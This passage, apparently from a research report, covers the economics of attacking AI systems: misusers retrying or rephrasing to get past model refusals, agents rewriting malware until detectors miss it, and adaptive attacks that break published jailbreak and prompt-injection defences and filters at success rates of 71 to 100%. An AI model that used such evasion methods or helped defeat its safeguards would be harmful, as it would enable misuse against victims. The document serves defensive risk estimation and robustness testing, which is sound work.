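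Gmail was an exception. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examined how it scans attachments. Running every specialised scanner on every file would take too long, so a small model called Magika identifies each file's type and sends it to the right scanner. Google had published the same Magika weights it used in Gmail, so an attacker could prepare a file on a private copy before sending anything to Gmail. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers got Magika to misidentify 90% of malware samples, and they confirmed with Google's help that such files could pass the whole system.

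This was easier than the usual method of disguising what the malware does well enough to fool a specialised scanner. Google then deployed a defended version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved, but they aimed to make this component expensive enough to attack that it is "no longer the weakest link". They also report very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system. Their own attack was research, so it proves that the weakness existed, but not that any criminal had found it.

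### What people did with language models

Attackers can get past a chatbot's refusals with ordinary language, so they have even less need for gradient-based attacks. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that when Gemini refused attackers' requests, they rephrased them or pasted in public jailbreak prompts, without success. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses describes people adding AI to their old methods to work faster. In the suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

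By late 2026 many attackers were avoiding the best-guarded models. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says that older open models such as DeepSeek's have safeguards that are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can open a new session and try again. Retrying in this way is repeated sampling done by hand, and it costs almost nothing. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent a target and only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

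On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software written for authorised security testing, which lets an AI agent search a network for weaknesses. They combined it with cheap open models or access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

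Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, the study recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, and the most common use was preparing for attacks, which 67.3% of the accounts did. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so people who tried once and gave up are probably missing.

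Some attackers did make a sustained effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. It also used AI agents to automate a job that used to slow spies down. When a security product began detecting one of the group's programs, the agents rewrote and retested the program until it went undetected.

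That procedure resembles the query attacks in the academic literature, but uses trial and error instead of gradients. It also weakens one argument from 2022. The attackers in the phishing study relied on fixed tricks, perhaps because adapting to a detector took skilled people a long time, but an agent can now do that work. Anthropic says the burden has shifted back onto defenders, who may now have to write new detections faster than the attacker's agents can evade them.

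Less patient criminals looked for exposed access keys. One operator, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and access codes. The group's affiliates also stole AI access keys from their victims and ran further attacks on one of them for about three weeks. In one case, a single stolen code led to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. No defence of a model's safeguards would have prevented the original theft.

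### Why most weaknesses go unused

If attacks are this cheap, it is puzzling that most people escape them. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained this by the economics of attacking a large population. Somebody who attacks one person needs only that person's weakest point. Somebody who attacks a million people needs the method to pay on average:

share of attempts that succeed × gain per success > cost per attempt.

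One of their examples is a bank password made from a dog's name. Suppose, using invented figures, that one account in 1,000 has such a password and holds $500. Learning a customer's dog's name is then worth an average of 50 cents to a thief. If finding it takes ten minutes of work at $15 an hour, it costs $2.50, and the thief loses an average of $2 per person. The attack can therefore lose money overall even if thousands of accounts are easy to open. People who use their dog's name as a password are protected because most other people don't, which makes the search unprofitable.

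Attackers' use of software flaws follows a similar pattern. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, found evidence of real attacks on 5.5% of the roughly 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. This is a minimum, since it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. An attacker who can already exploit a flaw that affects many targets gains little from learning to exploit another.

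AI has since made flaws much easier to find. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. If the number of known flaws doubles while attackers keep using the same ones, the exploited share halves without making anyone safer. A low share is mainly useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

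The same caution applies to jailbreaks. A tester may find a hundred that work, but a misuser may need only one, so removing the other ninety-nine may change nothing. Unlike a dog's name used as a password, though, a universal jailbreak can be reused.

### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker with several routes takes the one that leaves the most after costs. Suppose a strong hosted model A would bring an attacker a gain of G_A and costs C_A to break, while a weaker model B would bring G_B and costs C_B. The attacker stays with A as long as

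G_A − C_A > G_B − C_B.

Suppose model A is worth $10,000 to an attacker and costs $100 to break. Model B is an open model that does the job nearly as well, so it is worth $9,000, and it costs $10 to set up. The attacker switches to B once breaking A costs more than $1,010. Further spending on A's safeguards then has no effect on this attacker, who is only $910 worse off than when breaking A cost $100, even if it now costs a million dollars. If the harm to victims is proportional to the model's worth to the attacker, the switch prevents a tenth of it.

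Now suppose B is much weaker and worth only $500 to the attacker. The attacker stays with A until its price passes $9,510, and switching to B then prevents 95% of the harm. The same safeguards protect the public well in this case but badly in the first, though A's developer would see misuse of its model end in both. The same reasoning applies to FAR.AI's prices, since an attacker who can do the job with Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend $14,200 looking for a way into a better-guarded model.

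The evidence that attackers switch is mostly indirect. The NCSC's observation about open models is consistent with this, but attackers may have picked those models because they were cheap, not because another model had refused. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards on the most capable models may have pushed attackers towards the others. But the others may also have been good enough and cost less, or Anthropic may have missed something. The US government had also restricted Fable 5 for part of the period.

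People pay illegal resellers for access to hosted models even though they could download an open model for free, which is evidence that the gap between hosted and open models still matters. Some buyers may lack the hardware to run an open model, but others presumably want the better model. Hardening the hosted model deprives those buyers of capabilities that open models lack.

A's safeguards protect its present abilities only until open models match them. If that takes nine months, the protection lasts about nine months, however strong the safeguards are. The software around a model can close the gap sooner. Johnson reports that a well-built harness, the program that directs a model and gives it tools and memory, can turn an easily available open model into a powerful hacking tool for a skilled user. A developer who compares only the bare models would overestimate how much an attacker loses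 by switching to an open one.

Substitution is harder when the attacker's target is the model's owner. An attacker who wants the files a company's AI assistant can read gains nothing by breaking a different company's assistant, but can try other ways into the same company, such as a phishing email or an unpatched server. Hardening the assistant helps until it is no longer the easiest way in, which is the standard Nasr and colleagues set for Gmail.

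### What the record leaves out

All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for better forensic methods. Even if investigators examine 100 phishing pages and find no adversarial examples, up to 3% of such pages could still contain one, at 95% confidence. Companies' reports also don't cover models that attackers run on their own machines. If attackers move to open models, a developer's count of misuse falls even if total misuse doesn't.

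The second objection is that attackers may be willing to spend more than they have so far. An attacker who spends $10 on an easy route might have been willing to spend $5,000, but a record of past attacks shows only the $10. Some easy routes close, as when a company patches a server or the police shut down a reseller, and the attacker may then pay for the next one. The companies that copied Claude had no easy route, because only Claude could supply Claude's answers, and they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Low spending in the past is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would spend if they had no easier route.

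Attackers can keep using open models they have already downloaded, even if their other alternatives close. They will probably never need to break a strongly guarded model for a task that today's open models do well. The objection is strongest for abilities that only hosted models have, and attackers have had little time to show what they would pay for those.

Automation weakens the reassuring evidence more directly, because so much of it depends on labour being expensive. In the dog's-name example, an agent that found each name for ten cents would turn a loss of $2 per person into a profit of 40 cents, or $400,000 over a million people, without any change to the passwords or the bank. Anthropic reports that a lone hacktivist, separate groups of criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against several victims, work that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Coding agents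 can already improve the search for jailbreaks, so attackers may soon be able to use gradient-based methods without understanding them.

According to Martin, the NCSC finds current automated attack tools easy to spot because they try so many things so quickly, but it warns that later versions may be built for stealth. Defenders would then get less warning, and researchers would have even less evidence for estimating what attackers spend.

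## How can a defender turn an attack's cost into an estimate of risk?

Deterrence depends on who might spend what an attack requires, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would then do. The defender can start with the attacker's calculation.

### The attacker's choice and the defender's loss

An attacker who wants money and weighs the odds will attack if

s × G > C + q × L,

where s is the chance that the attack works, G the gain if it does, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance that someone catches the attacker, and L what the attacker would then lose.

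Suppose an attack earns $1,000 when it succeeds and succeeds half the time, so it brings in $500 on average. It costs $100 to run, and a 2% chance of being detected and penalized $10,000 adds an expected cost of $200. The attacker expects to make $200 and goes ahead. Raising the cost of running the attack above $300 or the chance of detection above 4% would prevent it.

The jailbreak prices that Timm and colleagues calculate already include the cost of failed attempts. If a defender uses one of these prices for C, then s must be the probability that the crime succeeds once the model has cooperated.

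The defender's expected loss in a year is

N × s × H,

where N is the number of attempts and H the harm from each success. The attacker's cost isn't in this formula. It reduces the loss mainly by reducing N, because people drop out when the attack no longer pays.

With 1,000 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and $2,000 of harm per success, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that deters 60% of the attempts saves $60,000 a year if the remaining attackers are no more capable or harmful than those deterred. It is worth having if it costs less than that, including the cost to honest users. Much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little.

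### When a robust model pays for itself

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) makes this kind of comparison for robust classifiers, which are harder to fool but usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by using the robust model, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error on an attack costs c_a.

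Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others. The average cost of errors per prediction is then

- ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p
- robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

The two are equal when

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = p × A. For a model that is 95% accurate when 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model's accuracy has to stay above 94.05%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks. At 94.05% accuracy, the robust model gets about 94 of these right but makes about 94 more mistakes than the original model on the other 9,900, so the company gains nothing.

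Errors caused by attacks often cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may repay voluntarily or under a court order, but a fraudster may already have moved the money out of reach. The table applies the formula to a model that is 95% accurate.

| Cost of an attack error, ordinary error = 1 | Accuracy needed, 1% attacks | Accuracy needed, 0.01% attacks |
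|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05% | 94.99% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 47.3% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 86.4% |

A bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary bad borrower could accept a much less accurate model if 1% of applications were fraudulent. If only one in 10,000 applications were fraudulent, it could give up less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The assumptions favour the robust model. The diffusion defence described earlier classified only about 46% of attacked pictures correctly after researchers improved the attack. If all errors are equally harmful, a model that stops half the attacks can lose only about half as much accuracy as one that stops them all and still be worth using.

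Robust training also costs more than ordinary training. Raff and colleagues put ordinary training at $40 to $100,000 and say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose robust training raises the training cost from $10,000 to $1 million and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model makes 45,000 fewer errors in 10 million predictions. The extra spending pays off only if each error costs more than $22. If accuracy fell by a full percentage point, it would never pay off.

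Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first look for cheaper ways to reduce p, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a company checks 300 and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of predictions.

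Raff and colleagues describe a case of fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition. The attackers stole photographs, animated them with deepfakes and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest that registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy than a more robust face model.

They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. Antivirus software is another difficult case, because anyone can buy a copy and take it apart. They also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their other security. The share p therefore depends partly on what the defender does, and it may be low today but rise once attackers learn that the model is easy to fool.

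### From testers' hours to expected harm

Chatbot developers can't easily use this formula, because they have no reliable count of misusers and a jailbreak is only one step towards harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for this situation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer and covers only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

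The method starts by testing the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests representing what a misuser would need. Each tester tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. The testers should be more skilled than novice misusers and have at least the same resources, including money to buy jailbreaks. They earn more if they succeed, and they shouldn't own shares in the developer.

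Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer leaves the account open and adds time to the tester's total. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team couldn't use.

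Next, experts estimate how long novices would be willing to work on an attempt, which Clymer and colleagues call the willingness-to-pay distribution. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of work, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it.

The safeguards stretch the second of these curves over more days. A novice who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to the unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

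Finally, the developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time that novices are willing to spend, then multiplies that average by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the model gives the risk that the model adds.

In this example with invented numbers, ten novices make one attempt each per year. Eight will work for 60 days and two for 120. Safeguards double the time any set of requests takes. With the unprotected model, 30 days of work gives a 1.5% chance of success, so with safeguards the same chance takes 60 days.

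| | Success after 60 days | Success after 120 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Unprotected model | 4% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Model with safeguards | 1.5% | 4% | 0.20 |

The unprotected model adds 0.40 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.08, so the safeguards remove 80% of the added risk. If each success did $100 million of harm, the added loss would fall from $40 million a year to $8 million. If evading the safeguards took so long that novices succeeded less often than in the top row, they would do better without the model, so the developer shouldn't count the added risk as less than zero.

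The same method applies to the seven hours that an expert from the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak. If a novice could do it as quickly and the jailbreak kept working, it would add less than one working day to a 60-day attempt and hardly change the risk. But if the developer blocked each jailbreak within a day, the novice would need another seven hours for every eight-hour day of useful work, and the attempt would take almost twice as long. The developer's response time can therefore matter more than the time needed to find the first jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

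The calculation relies on six assumptions:

1. Novices can't succeed in under two weeks.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The model changes the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards.
6. They make a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't gain much from more.

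Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false but argue that a developer can choose conservative numbers. The third is especially doubtful because one published jailbreak can help every novice at once.

Clymer and colleagues therefore also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. The developer had promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it would have acted in time. However, the three months depend on the example settings, and the researchers call the one-month figure arbitrary.

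The UK AI Security Institute's summary of this work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that developers need to know what test result is good enough for a given level of risk. The method gives them a way to work that out, but Clymer and colleagues describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that choosing cautious values for every input could produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

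### Who gives up at seven hours

How patience varies among attackers can matter more than the average time an attack takes. The table shows how the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in the institute's tests might affect a hypothetical population of 1,000 attackers who would all succeed if an attack took ten minutes.

| Group | People | Most time each will spend | Harm per person who gets in | Total harm at ten minutes | Total harm at seven hours |
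|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 800 | 30 minutes | $10 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Opportunists | 150 | 3 hours | $1,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Committed criminals | 45 | 40 hours | $20,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Organised groups | 5 | 2,000 hours | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The extra time deters 950 of the 1,000 attackers but reduces the total harm by less than 3%, from $6.06 million to $5.9 million. If every successful attacker did the same amount of harm, the total would fall by 95%. A developer therefore needs to know whether the most patient attackers are also the most harmful. For harassment they may not be, since an impulsive person can do a lot of damage.

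The result also depends on the attackers' skill. An expert needs seven hours, but if the criminals in the table needed ten times as long, they would also give up, and the harm would then fall by about 17%. However, if one of the 50 who remain publishes a working jailbreak, the other 950 may be able to copy it in ten minutes.

### Sorting attackers by budget

A few well-funded groups can account for most of the harm, so a defender may want to estimate the risk from each class of attacker separately. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, defined five levels of attacker for its work on the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of AI developers' research.

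| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual criminal hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million | Many state intelligence agencies |
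| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for top priorities |

Level 3 also includes insiders, who have less money but can already reach sensitive systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at level 4, but only a handful at level 5.

FAR.AI's minimum cost of $14,200 for breaking the strongest models by random search is more than the whole budget at levels 1 and 2, but 1.4% of the budget at level 3. The novices that Clymer and colleagues describe could have almost three times the level 2 budget, but much less skill. These budgets are what attackers can afford for one operation, and many would spend far less on a jailbreak.

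When the attacker is a state, even a careful estimate of the full cost can be misleading. RAND points out that states develop tools and keep them for reuse, so each additional attack costs them much less than the first. If a state spends $500,000 on a way into a web browser and uses it on 100 targets, the average cost is $5,000 per target, but the hundredth use may cost almost nothing.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, classifies attacks by more than money. Its methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), has evaluators estimate an attack's "attack potential" from five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) assigns up to 19 points for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for opportunity. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems*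 lists the resulting bands: Basic up to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic from 10 to 13, Moderate from 14 to 19, High from 20 to 24, and Beyond High from 25.

A universal jailbreak that several experts found in less than a week would score 1 point for time and 8 for expertise. If they used only public information, ordinary computers and an account with no limits, the total would be 9, which is still in the lowest band. Strict bans could add as many as 10 points for difficulty of access and move the attack into the Moderate band.

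A single score doesn't distinguish between discovering an attack and repeating it. According to GlobalPlatform, the scheme for smartcards scores these separately. The time needed to discover an attack adds 1 to 6 points, and the time needed to repeat it adds 3 to 10. A method that takes months to find but less than a day to repeat scores much lower than one that takes months every time. Separate scores would also suit universal jailbreaks.

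A product passes its evaluation if attackers up to a stated level can't break it. Evaluators also list some weaknesses that only stronger attackers could use. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance for evaluators in Sweden, requires them to report only the weaknesses one level up, because they will rarely notice weaknesses that are harder to exploit. A customer who fears a state's intelligence service can therefore learn little from a certificate of resistance to Basic attacks.

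Neither classification gives the number of attackers in a class or the harm they would do. The defender has to estimate both, then sum N × s × H over the classes.

### When one success is a catastrophe

These calculations are least reliable when a single success could kill many people. The attacker may not want money, in which case G has no dollar value, and someone who expects to die may not care about prison, so L may not deter them. An attacker with the necessary skill will then go ahead as long as C is within their budget.

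If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the defender has to care most about the fastest capable attacker, so the average time needed to break a model can be badly misleading. Suppose nine testers each need 110 hours and the tenth needs ten. The average is 100 hours, but an attacker like the tenth tester needs only ten. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each tester, which preserves some of the differences that an average hides.

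Risk also depends on the number of attempts, because success estimates like RAND's apply to a single operation. If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 18%. If safeguards deterred 90% of the attempts at random, that chance would fall to 2%. But safeguards are more likely to deter the least capable attackers. If the remaining attempts each had a 0.5% chance of success, the ten-year chance would be 9.5%, so cutting attempts by 90% would only about halve the risk.

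Halving the risk of a catastrophe is valuable even if the remaining risk is too high to accept. Friction, meaning anything that makes an attempt slower or more tedious, also gives the defender more time to notice the attempt. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each day of detecting an attempt. It will catch 51% of attempts that last 14 days and 76% of those that last 28. Doubling the length of an attempt would therefore roughly halve the share that escapes detection, even if no attacker gave up.

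The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the model and can act on what they find, so it doesn't help when the attacker runs a downloaded model. Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave open what to do about harm that happens too quickly for the developer to respond.

Uncertain inputs are a larger problem here than in estimating the risk of ordinary crime. A bank can check its estimates against thousands of past frauds, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by misusing AI. If one expert thinks an attempt has a 1% chance of success and another thinks 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the first expert's estimate. Measuring the cost of a jailbreak more precisely would do little to settle that disagreement.

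A defender can also reduce risk through measures outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure. In Clymer and colleagues' method, these measures lower either the harm each successful attempt causes or the chance that an attempt succeeds. Unlike safeguards on a hosted model, they also protect against people who use a different model or none at all.

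## How should a claim of robustness be tested and stated?

Every estimate of risk starts from a measured success rate or price, and a weak test makes attacks look less successful or more expensive than they are. A common mistake is to try only attacks that other people designed against other systems. A defence that blocks these may only be able to recognise those particular attacks.

### Twelve defences, tested again

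*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed collection of known attacks or an automated search that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed the attacker plenty of computing power.

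| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case |
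| | MELON | 95% |

The tests used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but the contrast with earlier results is clear. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%.

Most of the difference seems to come from effort rather than inside knowledge. MELON relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. A search that used no knowledge of the check still succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised that to 95%.

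Automated search also missed attacks that people found. More than 500 people competed online to break some of the defences. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. But a case counted as a success for the contestants if any one of them broke it, so the 100% is weak evidence of what a typical attacker could do alone.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much breaking it would cost. They argue that a defence which falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours lacks the kind of security a cipher has. This is close to the 2018 objection to limits on an attacker's computing power. At two dollars per GPU-hour, a hypothetical cluster of a hundred GPUs would cost $4,800 for a day. That may be more than a fraudster would pay to reach one victim's files, so a defence can fail this test and still deter some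 attackers. Its inventor would then have to claim that breaking it costs $4,800, not that attacks have a success rate near zero.

They concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. When they attacked the filters, they could also see each filter's confidence score, which a provider can hide.

A fixed set of attacks is still a reasonable minimum test. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails theirs lacks state-of-the-art safeguards, but that one that passes may still be insecure.

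Some newer defences for AI agents check the action an agent is about to take instead of trying to recognise hostile text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them against attackers who know the rules the defence enforces. It reports that, as of June 2026, nobody knew whether these defences would withstand a strong attack of that kind or fail as the older ones had.

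### What counts as a success

The success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight published attacks on three small open models and scored the same 50 requests in three ways. One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Switching from the first method to the second moved it from the best of the eight attacks to the worst. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

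Repeated attempts make a grader more likely to record a false success. The automated grader that Timm and colleagues used wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If such errors were independent, 100 failed attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one false success. The grader also missed 23.6% of real successes, which makes a model look safer than it is.

Testers also need to know how often the model would give harmful answers without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When they sent each request once, it gave no harmful answers by the stricter judge's standard. When they sent each one 100 times, it gave at least one such answer to half of the requests, or about 42% by their own informal reading. An attack that succeeds on half of these requests in 100 tries therefore does no better than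 plain repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered requests the same number of tries as the attack.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues replace the single success rate with a curve of success against computation. They run an attack on each request for up to ten steps, stop when it works, and record the number of operations used. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, which they call the risk, against the average number of operations used per request.

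In an invented example, an attack is tried on four requests, and each step of the attack takes 10 trillion operations. It breaks one request at step 1, another at step 2 and a third at step 4, but never breaks the last.

| Step limit | Requests broken | Average operations per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 trillion |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 trillion |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 trillion |

The average rises more slowly than the step limit because the attacker stops working on a request once it is broken. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average compute used per request when the share of broken requests first reaches half, here 17.5 trillion operations. The compute per success is higher, at 35 trillion operations, because the attacker has used 70 trillion in total and broken two requests.

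The second measure, average efficiency, describes how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. The formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average amount of computation used, which gives the curve's average height. The published figures are in risk per trillion operations, which implies dividing by computation again. Either way, a curve that rises early scores higher than one that reaches the same point late.

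Average efficiency is a useful measure when an attack never breaks half the requests. After the first stage of instruction training, neither the gradient-guided search nor the rewriting attack reached 50% risk on the Tulu 3 model within ten steps. Compute to 50% risk was therefore infinite for both, but the rewriting attack's average efficiency was seven times that of the search.

The curves are most informative when they cover several attacks. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to reach 50% risk for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

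| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

A developer who tested only the gradient-guided search could truthfully report a 20-fold increase, but an attacker would use the templates instead. At the GPU speed and rent assumed earlier, the 22.8 trillion operations cost about a hundredth of a cent. A claim of robustness should state the price of the cheapest attack and how much that price has increased.

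Safety training can make one attack easier while making others harder. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gradient-guided search succeeded on 36% of requests in ten steps. On a version with extra safety training, it succeeded on 67%, although rewriting and templates had both become harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the extra training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings the search produces.

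The cheapest attack may also differ from one request to the next. Carlini and colleagues advise counting a target as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If two attacks each break half the targets, an attacker who can use both may break anywhere from half to all of them, and the two average success rates don't show how many.

### One total or separate counts

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to adding every resource into one count of operations, because the total hides how often the attacker has to query the target. It proposes comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model, for three reasons. Every black-box attack has to call the target, whereas only some use a helper model or gradients. Providers limit and monitor those calls. A tester can count the calls exactly but can only guess the number of operations inside a closed model.

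A retest of 11 attacks allowed up to 100 calls per request. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a search guided by another language model had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. After 100 calls, repeated sampling was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%. The best attack depends on how many calls the attacker can make, so testing with only one call limit can lead to a wrong claim about which attack is cheapest.

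He et al. count calls to the attacker's helper model separately. In a later test with at most 20 calls to the target model per request, the guided search averaged about 50 helper calls. Among the existing attacks that used a helper model, none made the fewest calls of both kinds.

The method has gaps, some of which the paper lists. It leaves out the length of each call, the provider's prices and the hours people spent writing templates. It also counts calls that trigger a filter the same as calls that don't, although the work on flagged queries showed that their prices can differ by a factor of thousands. When the attacker has downloaded the model, nobody is watching the calls, so the number of operations is the better measure.

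The two approaches can give opposite rankings. In a hypothetical example, attack A needs 4 target calls and 20 helper calls, while attack B needs 40 target calls and no helper calls. A is cheaper whenever a target call costs more than 0.56 times as much as a helper call. If the target is a hosted model and each call to it carries an expected loss of 25 cents from losing accounts, A costs about $1 and B about $10. If the target is a small model on the attacker's own machine and the helper is a large model, B is probably cheaper.

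The test report should give the count for each resource separately, so that readers can calculate the total cost to a particular attacker using the prices that attacker faces. Readers can't recover the separate counts if the report gives only a total.

### What "none found" proves

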